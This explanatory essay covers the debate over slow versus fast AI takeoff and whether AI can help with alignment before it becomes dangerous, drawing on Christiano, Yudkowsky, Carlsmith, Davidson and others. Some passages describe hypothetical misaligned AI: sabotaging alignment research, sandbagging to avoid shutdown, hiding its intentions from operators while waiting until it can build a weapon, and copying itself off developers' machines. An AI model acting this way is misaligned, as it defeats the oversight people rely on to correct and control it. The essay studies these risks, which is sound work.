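# Slow takeoff and whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes an existential danger

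## The argument in outline and where it came from

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Researchers have no agreed method for aligning systems far more capable than people, and many worry that such a system, if misaligned, could permanently take control from humanity. One proposal is to hand much of the research to AI. Developers would take systems that are good enough to do alignment research but too weak to overpower anyone, use them to work out how to align somewhat stronger systems, then repeat the process with those. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes the wider strategy as using future AI labour to improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem, without first waiting for people to make radical progress on it.

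The strategy works only if AI becomes helpful before it becomes dangerous, with enough time in between for people to use the help.

### Takeoff, timelines and two thresholds

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A slow takeoff has substantial intermediate stages; in a fast one, those stages are few or brief. A timeline, by contrast, is the date by which a given capability arrives. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 and think it will far outgrow that level within a week, or expect it in 2030 after long, visible progress. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth) argues that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it is worth giving up some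 time now for a slower takeoff.

The argument depends on two levels of AI capability. The usefulness threshold, U, is the level at which AI adds substantially to alignment research. The danger threshold, D, is the level at which misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity, given the defences in place at the time. If AI reaches U first, the window is the calendar time before it reaches D. Carlsmith calls the range between the two levels the "sweet spot", and he sets its lower limit high, requiring AI that can radically improve safety.

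Both thresholds can move. U depends on how much help one has in mind. AI systems already label the parts of neural networks, sort experimental transcripts and check other models' reasoning for signs of cheating, so by a low standard AI has already passed U. A system that comes up with research ideas, criticises them, runs the experiments and interprets the results would meet a much higher standard. D depends on what stands in an AI's way. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out of its developer's machines. Defences like this, which AI labour could help build, might let the world survive a level of capability that would otherwise be fatal.

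In a toy example with invented numbers, capability is measured on a single scale, stands at 40 today and rises by 10 points a year. If AI becomes useful at U = 60 and dangerous at D = 80, it reaches those levels in year 2 and year 4, so the window between them is two years. At a constant speed g, the window is W = (D − U) / g. If the speed varies with the capability level c, the window is the integral of 1/g(c) from U to D.

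| Case | U | D | Points per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60 | 80 | 10 | Window of two years |
| AI speeds up its own development from U onwards | 60 | 80 | 10, then 40 | Window of six months |
| Stronger defences | 60 | 90 | 10 | Window of three years |
| Danger first | 80 | 60 | 10 | D in year 2, U in year 4, no window |
| Danger first, slow progress | 80 | 60 | 2 | D in year 10, U in year 20, no window |

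The formula depends only on the speed of progress between the thresholds, so AI could progress steadily for ten years before reaching U and the window after it could still last only a few weeks.

A slow takeoff also helps little if AI becomes dangerous before it can help with alignment. Cutting progress to a fifth of its speed postpones the disaster from year 2 to year 10, but AI still doesn't give the help that the plan relies on at any point in those ten years. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that AI might reach the level needed to disempower humanity before the level needed to improve humanity's competence radically. For example, an AI might learn to break into computer networks long before it could judge whether an alignment proposal is sound. The speed of takeoff determines how long each stretch of the curve lasts, but does not by itself determine where the thresholds lie. Still, a slow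 rise gives people time to strengthen their defences and so raise D, which could indirectly correct a bad order.

The single scale is a simplification. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay accepted it for a toy model but asked whose capabilities and whose safety the model tracks, since survival depends on every developer, including the careless ones. The objection seems right, because the window closes for everybody when the first misaligned system anywhere passes D.

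### The five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI capability rises through intermediate levels on its way to overwhelming power.
2. The level that is useful for alignment lies below the level that endangers humanity (U is below D).
3. The time between the two is long enough.
4. People use that time, and the AI they then have, for alignment work.
5. The work suffices to align the systems that come after.

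The conclusion depends on all five premises, so someone can find each one plausible and still doubt the plan. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, since people can act to make several of the premises true, and they might also respond to a failed premise by halting the development of stronger systems.

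Carlsmith is sympathetic to the strategy but lists ways it could fail, each of which challenges one of the premises. There may be no sweet spot (premise 2), or developers may "blow through" it too fast for it to matter (premise 3). Companies and governments may put too little money and computing power into safety work (premise 4). People may be unable to tell good AI-written alignment research from bad, or the AIs may sabotage that work in particular because they do not want it to succeed (premise 5).

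Other critics reject the scheme more fundamentally. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that it contains an "ordering error", because people must achieve alignment before they can use AIs safely and effectively. In their view, capability alone never makes an AI useful for this purpose, since nobody could rely on what it produced. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims that an "AI scientist" will not solve AI safety, but also that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. It warns that it states these points in their strongest form, without hedges. If both claims were true, premise 5 would be false, but its being false would matter less.

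### A prediction or a condition

The "must" in "Useful capabilities must come well before dangerous ones" can express an inference about the facts, as in "It must be raining," or a requirement, as in "The brakes must work." A requirement can hold even when it isn't met, as when a car has no brakes.

If the sentence is a prediction, it needs evidence about how AI develops. A supporter might argue, for example, that helping with research is easier than defeating a civilisation that is defending itself. The sentence can also be read as a condition for the plan to work, in which case it follows from the plan alone and stays true even if danger comes first and the plan fails. Carlsmith states such a condition in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he says that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity,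 and that without it humanity loses. He thinks it is unclear whether we will get to benefit from a sweet spot, especially for long, so he does not make the matching prediction. The first step of the strategy he outlines is to "get to/create" a sweet spot. The remaining steps are to stay there as long as possible, draw the useful capabilities out of the AIs, do a great deal of safety work with them, and hope that things are much better afterwards.

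It is easy to mistake the condition for a prediction, and to plan as though the order were assured because the plan would fail without it. Other routes to survival don't depend on this condition. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, held that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the enhanced humans. Carlsmith thinks this would require something like a sustained global pause in the meantime, and his doubts that anyone could achieve one are a large part of his case for using AI labour.

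### From one AI in a basement to automated laboratories

The dispute about takeoff is older than the plan. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". MIRI, where Yudkowsky works, later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to suddenly take over the world economy. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team spent years building tools to build better tools and in 1968 demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands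 of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently.

Yudkowsky answered that every earlier process of improvement had stayed fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection produced better animals without becoming a better process, apart from rare steps such as the evolution of sex, and human science advanced while the human brain stayed the same. An AI that rewrites its own code would improve the process that makes the improvements. In *Hard Takeoff* he compared this to interest on a bond. If the bondholder spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, y = mt, but if the interest is reinvested, dy/dt = my and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). He argued that a chain of such loops should either peter out or grow explosively (go "FOOM"), and that a gentle rise would require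 diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called a narrow "keyhole".

The bond does not support such a sharp choice because, as one reader objected, m can take any value, and a small m gives slow exponential growth. Yudkowsky argued more convincingly in the comments that the speeds humans see as gradual are a small fraction of all possible speeds, so a self-improving AI is unlikely to improve at one of them. Another commenter replied that AI improves at a human pace at first, because people do the work of improving it, possibly for many years, until it is very intelligent. AI could first help with alignment during those years, so it matters a good deal whether the commenter was right. Yudkowsky expected the sharp acceleration to come when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. Alignment research takes much the same skill, so on his view AI would become good at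 it at about the time its intelligence explodes, leaving almost no time for it to help.

Hanson replied that the ability to rewrite oneself does not by itself bring the wisdom to do it usefully. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as a cheap machine in a basement that becomes able to take over the world in, say, a weekend. He countered that dozens of factors affecting growth came and went over the last few million years, but overall growth sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that each time the gains spread more equally than before. He called this record a weak guide, and three cases can hardly provide a stronger one. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

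The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate a common scale in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a summary by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then writing for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A fast takeoff would leave no time for a research programme. These terms have since changed meaning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano became a leading advocate of the gradualist view with his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Many such takeoffs would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

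Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, people in a slow takeoff can test AIs slightly below human level and correct their mistakes, while in a fast one they need a finished theory of alignment beforehand because they have no chance for trial and error. Alexander adds that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

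Much of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) was about whether progress comes in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky also attacked the later premises. He expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly dies. He also doubted that people would make good use of a warning, pointing out that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. He thought that if an AI's behaviour frightened some developers into stopping to align it, they would fail and somebody else would carry on.

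The question has since become more practical because AI companies made automating research a goal. According to Carlsmith, OpenAI's former "superalignment" team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale up its work with vast computing power. In 2024, a group of international scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line that AI should not be able to make itself or any other AI more capable without people's explicit approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, and proposes four minimum safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development.

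In this newer debate, the self-improving system is a whole research organisation, including its human staff and its AI systems. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops inside it. In the first, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the second, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next systems safe. The plan requires the second loop to outpace the first or hold it back. If alignment research is limited by human labour while capabilities research is not, Carlsmith expects developers to quickly end up with systems too capable to control, unless there is large and sustained restraint.

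## What "slow takeoff" means and how it is measured

Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles over two. World output is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation.

### The test in growth rates

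If output doubles in T years at a steady rate, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year.

| Output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a current doubling time for world output of about 25 years, or growth of about 3 per cent a year. To pass the test, growth would have to average 19 per cent a year over four years before output first doubles in a single year. Growth can vary within the four years, as long as output at least doubles by the end.

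Two hypothetical economies each start with an output of 100. In both, year 8 is the first calendar year in which output doubles.

| Year | Growth, economy A | Output, economy A | Growth, economy B | Output, economy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 9% | 118 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 15% | 136 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 25% | 169 | 8% | 125 |
| 6 | 40% | 237 | 12% | 140 |
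| 7 | 65% | 391 | 20% | 168 |
| 8 | 110% | 822 | 150% | 420 |

Economy A passes because its output more than doubles in four years, from 108 at the end of year 2 to 237 at the end of year 6, and its one-year doubling comes later. Economy B fails because its output rises only from 110 to 168 in the four years before year 8.

The cut-off between slow and fast takeoff is sharp, but worlds on either side of it can look very similar. Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but said nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the cut-off. He put the probability of a truly abrupt leap below 10 per cent.

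### Why "slow" can mean more change, sooner

At the end of year 7, economy A is more than twice the size of economy B, so the "slow" world has changed more. In a fast takeoff, the strongest AI arrives in a world that still looks fairly ordinary. Christiano thinks his disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff is mostly about the period before that, when only weaker AI exists.

In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. The two invented economies take off in the same year only by assumption. He argued that when superintelligence comes within reach depends on how AI works, which the two sides disagree about. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later than he does. He would draw the slow curve starting to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaching its own peak afterwards.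 Both descriptions can be true, because Christiano counts back from superintelligence while Yudkowsky counts forward from the present.

The term "slow takeoff" is easily misread as a takeoff that needs more calendar time. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that he long read it that way. He prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have many years left. Smooth progress is compatible with short timelines. Raemon weakly expects it to be quicker on average, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout, not just near the end.

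Even the word "smooth" can mislead, because a smooth takeoff can still be steep. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it.

### A check against economic history

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines whether a fast takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would have any precedent. The researchers extended his test to any length of time so that it could apply to centuries of very slow growth, and looked for periods in which world output doubled in n years although it had never before doubled in 4n years or less. They used Wikipedia's table of gross world product, most of which is based on 1998 estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

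They found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. The evidence for this older case is thin. Near the end of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. Doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that pace.

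The Industrial Revolution is not an exception, because output had already doubled at an intermediate speed before each faster doubling. The three centuries after 1300 come close to being one. Output doubled in those centuries and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200.

This gives the gradualists some weak support. The world has seen nothing like a fast takeoff for about five thousand years, but figures for prehistoric output are largely guesswork, and AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the result was temporarily wrong. Christiano said he meant his threshold to be faster than anything in history, but conceded that crossing it would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

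### World growth in 2026

The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the world economy will grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, down from 3.5 per cent in 2025, and by 3.4 per cent in 2027. The AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from high oil and gas prices, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the forecast assumes that the boom will moderate. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping growth near 3 per cent, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

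Growth at this rate is far too slow to double output in four years. Output has not doubled in a single year either, so Christiano's test has no result yet. But the figures do limit how soon a slow takeoff could happen. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2030, a slow takeoff would require output to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, growth would then have to average about 37 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by 2030 should therefore probably expect a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI improves smoothly.

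World economic growth doesn't measure how quickly AI is improving. Building data centres and making chips for them adds to output even if the AI that runs there turns out not to be useful. Ordinary growth is also consistent with both views so far, since the acceleration Christiano expects may still come and Yudkowsky expects none before the end. But the longer growth stays ordinary while AI becomes more capable, the harder it is for Christiano to explain.

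### Objections to output as a measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts check, argues that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the moment when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them at the same time. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could guide a political faction to power and still be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Speeding up the whole economy also requires factories and robots, which take years to build, and rival powers might keep their best systems off the market.

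Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. A commenter replied that growth had already picked up by then. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

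According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects output to accelerate first. Christiano thinks AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists.

Yudkowsky doubts that regulators would let AIs raise economic output. A self-driving car adds little to output until governments allow it on the road. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference either, because design is no longer the main obstacle. Alexander says output could also lag because a misaligned AI might pretend to be less capable than it is so that people don't switch it off.

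Measured output also depends on how statisticians weight different goods. Suppose AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. A basket that cost 100 now costs 55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over 50 and the same money buys 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in how cheaply AI can make those goods changes measured output by about a tenth.

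Even without delays or awkward baskets, output can jump late while AI improves at a steady pace. In a simple model Christiano has used, AI is a perfect substitute for people, and total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, AI output takes four years to climb from about 0.01 to 1, while total output rises from 1.01 to 2. A year later total output reaches 4. This is almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes it slow. If AI output quadruples every year, total output grows by only about half in the four years before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff is fast.

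AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in both versions. Christiano expects that, at least for a while, people and AI will produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would raise output earlier and favour a slow takeoff. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI* suggests a separate category for a slow takeoff in capability without economic consequences.

The test also doesn't cover the scenario Yudkowsky expects, in which growth stays ordinary until AI kills everyone and nobody is left to record a one-year doubling. He was willing to count AI converting the solar system over a few days as that doubling, and on this reading he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before it.

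Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer: small failures that people can learn from, widespread awareness of the risk, varied AI systems, capable AI in many projects, and a world that has visibly changed. He admits these are harder to measure than economic output, but he thinks they match what people care about. To show how poorly output can track these conditions, he imagines a government that takes over the major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but because it is so expensive, the economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though people lost control near the start.

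### Timing AI capability directly

The alternative is to measure the time between two levels of AI capability. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who worked on the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effects on the world grow. He measures capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2022. A task counts once AI could readily do it, even if nobody uses AI for it.

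Davidson's best guess for that interval was about three years. He guessed that people would take about ten years to deploy aligned AI in nearly all of the economy, because he expects ordinary delays, resistance from workers and organisations, and caution about handing over decisions. If AI is misaligned, he expects its impact to grow faster than its capabilities, because it could act without permission once it was able to take over.

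*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also separates capability from deployment, and adds the transformation of society as a further stage. It cites an expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap may come from wording, since according to the paper, different framings of a single definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

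In the model in Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the doubling time of world output falls as AI capability grows. It is 21.1 years a decade before AI can automate everything, 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 with two and 0.7 with one. These correspond to growth rates of about 3, 9, 33 and 170 per cent a year. This path is so close to Christiano's boundary that whether it counts as slow or fast depends on how one interpolates between those points. The model also assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as they develop it. With realistic delays, output would respond later, so the same progress in AI would be more likely to count as a fast takeoff.

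Capability milestones also have weaknesses. Davidson's slides acknowledge the objection that 20 per cent is an arbitrary starting point, and nobody publishes yearly statistics on what AI could do. The base year also matters, because machines and simple software may already have automated most of the thinking people did for a living in 1700, without coming close to general intelligence.

A capability measure is the better guide for premise 3, which concerns the length of the window. Researchers can start using a new system as soon as their company has built it, and Davidson expects AI's impact on AI research to track its capabilities fairly closely. The window could therefore open and close before world output changed much. Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI could disempower humanity before it added even $3 trillion a year to the economy, though he called this estimate especially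 uncertain.

His milestones don't coincide with U and D, since an AI might be useful for alignment, or dangerous, whether it can do a small or large share of the world's tasks. He also gives a version that counts only tasks in AI research and development, which is closer to the measure required for premise 3. World output is more relevant to premise 4, because visibly faster economic growth would give governments and companies a reason to pay for alignment work.

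## Whether AI progress comes smoothly or in jumps

The plan to have AI help with alignment first assumes that AI will pass through intermediate levels of capability before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expects this because nearly every other technology has developed that way. Yudkowsky thinks a smooth rise in some underlying quantity can suddenly change an AI's abilities, and that nobody can tell beforehand where the change will come.

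### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano argues from investors' incentives. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier, half as much would probably have been enough to train one that could transform the economy. Its owner would have collected six months of enormous profits, so somebody should already have built it.

This only works if the weaker AI is nearly as useful as the stronger one. Christiano thinks it will be, because builders optimise for usefulness. If a cheap change would make a product ten times better, competing companies will look for it, so large untapped gains should be rare wherever many well-funded people are searching. He expects jumps in neglected fields, however. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go.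 Christiano attributed its sudden success to a large laboratory entering a field that had belonged to individual programmers. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful, which would make such a leap much harder. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

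New ideas don't necessarily make progress jump. Christiano thinks a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest before it catches up. He gives solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. An observer can then track the continuous progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He expected AI to approach human usefulness this way in one domain after another, and then to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

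However, how crowded a field is depends on how broadly one defines it. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were working on balloons and airships, but few were working on powered heavier-than-air machines. AI research as a whole is crowded today, but a small group could still find a method that nobody else is pursuing. Christiano replies that this happens but accounts for only a small share of technological progress.

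### Yudkowsky's case for jumps

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but he denies that it must come much earlier or have nearly as much effect. In Chicago, a pile that almost sustained a nuclear chain reaction came only an hour before the first reactor that did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none was an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast as their first successful one. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of its ideas and carried 10 per cent as many transactions.

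A small change in a nuclear reactor can have a large effect. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before, n generations multiply the population by k^n. Ten thousand generations shrink the population to about one part in 22,000 at k = 0.999, but multiply it by about 22,000 at k = 1.001. Yudkowsky used these two values of k to argue that a self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that AI has no equivalent of neutrons dying out, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already past the threshold.

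A missing idea could also hold AI back until somebody finds it. Yudkowsky compared this to an AI system that starts working only after its builders learn of a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but thought it rarely happens to the leading ones, because they have already used the easy improvements.

An AI's choices could also produce a jump, even if its abilities improve gradually. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since it would probably be caught. If a slight improvement let it hide everything, it could act without being caught, and its behaviour would change completely. In an example from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, an AI's IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy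 humanity. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year. Slow regulators could also make gradual progress look like a jump by keeping a capable AI out of the economic statistics.

Yudkowsky complains that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then finds reasons each counterexample might not apply. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Scott Alexander defends the default by comparing progress to a gently sloping plateau. If you have crossed a thousand miles of it and met three cliffs, you need evidence before you believe that the biggest cliff yet is one mile ahead. That seems right as a starting point, but after three cliffs you also can't be very confident that there isn't a fourth.

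Both sides consider the atomic bomb the closest historical case to a jump. A week after the first conversation, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how far the bomb supports Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky said that a graph could make even nuclear weapons look like business as usual, for example by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending rather than per bomb. Christiano called the bomb an extreme case, but pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky then said that he expects AI to be different from coal, nuclear weapons or biology, and that he would worry about it much less otherwise. If he is right, earlier inventions cannot settle whether AI progress will be smooth.

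### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference, but the second was followed by language, mathematics and spaceships.

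Christiano answers that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were good at technology or science. A trait that hasn't been selected for can change very quickly, because the easy improvements haven't been made yet. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies do try to make their products useful, so they shouldn't miss such obvious improvements.

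Yudkowsky replied that natural selection wasn't favouring humans who could build nuclear power stations either. It favoured those who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the resulting brains were general enough for nuclear physics. He concluded that a design change as small as a few genes can open up a huge range of abilities at once. He conceded that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when people are aiming for it, but he thought this gave no reason to expect an AI with most of a human's generality and a tenth of the impact to come first.

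Christiano also argued that if generality is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs and slower systems to get it early. The first general AI would then be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but doubted that it would provide much extra time. A company could give the new system a hundred times more computing power, whereas early humans had no comparable way to enlarge their brains. The AI might also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code.

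Timing is a weak point for both of them. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, and there were intermediate stages, such as *Homo erectus*, which spread across much of the Old World. But animal evolution since the Cambrian period has taken about 500 million years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* maps that span onto the history of AI since 1955, a comparison it calls forced, and on that scale seven million years is about one year.

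*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply but reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A response under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that such changes very likely existed, since humans evolved. It remains unclear whether AI developers would fail to find equivalent changes to AI systems.

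Yudkowsky's example therefore shows that abrupt gains in generality are possible. It is weak evidence of how often they occur when thousands of people are searching for them, because it is a single case in which nobody was searching. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy but does not make it evidence for smooth progress.

### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky sees AlphaGo as a break in the trend. In his conversation with colleagues, Christiano tried to measure that break, first in stones, the head start a weaker Go player receives. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By 2017, DeepMind's best system was about 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend, and more computing power explained about three of those stones. Christiano estimated that the system was perhaps six years ahead of schedule.

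Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of Go strength in hindsight because they made the progress look predictable. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating based on how often players beat one another. Christiano replied that his stone figures were converted from Elo and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he also redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, and DeepMind's system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by programs playing against themselves, he settled on about ten years ahead.

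So his estimate of the jump grew from about six years to ten when he checked it. He still didn't think the jump counted for much against his view, because so few people had worked on Go before. In chess, which had attracted more effort, programs improved fairly steadily.

### The odds and the Olympiad forecast

Christiano once put the probability of a fast takeoff at about 30 per cent, and that of the more extreme kind Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no figure but was confident that the takeoff would be fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's slow takeoff a 69 per cent chance, down about 4 per cent after the debate. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

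Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked in time, because Yudkowsky's scenario looks like ordinary growth until the very end. Christiano offered a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of automation-driven economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But he admitted in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

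They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day, six-problem contest for secondary-school students. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold | 8% | at least 16% |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | no figure |

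Problem six would normally count as the hardest, with exceptions for certain combinations of topics. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 per cent. They bet what they called epistemic credit, not money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(0.16/0.08), or one bit, so a reader who had trusted them equally would now trust him twice as much as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought even one bit was too much, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

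In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold level at the contest. Some traders in the prediction market on the forecast had been unsure whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. Christiano, quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred the earlier and more precise deadline. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

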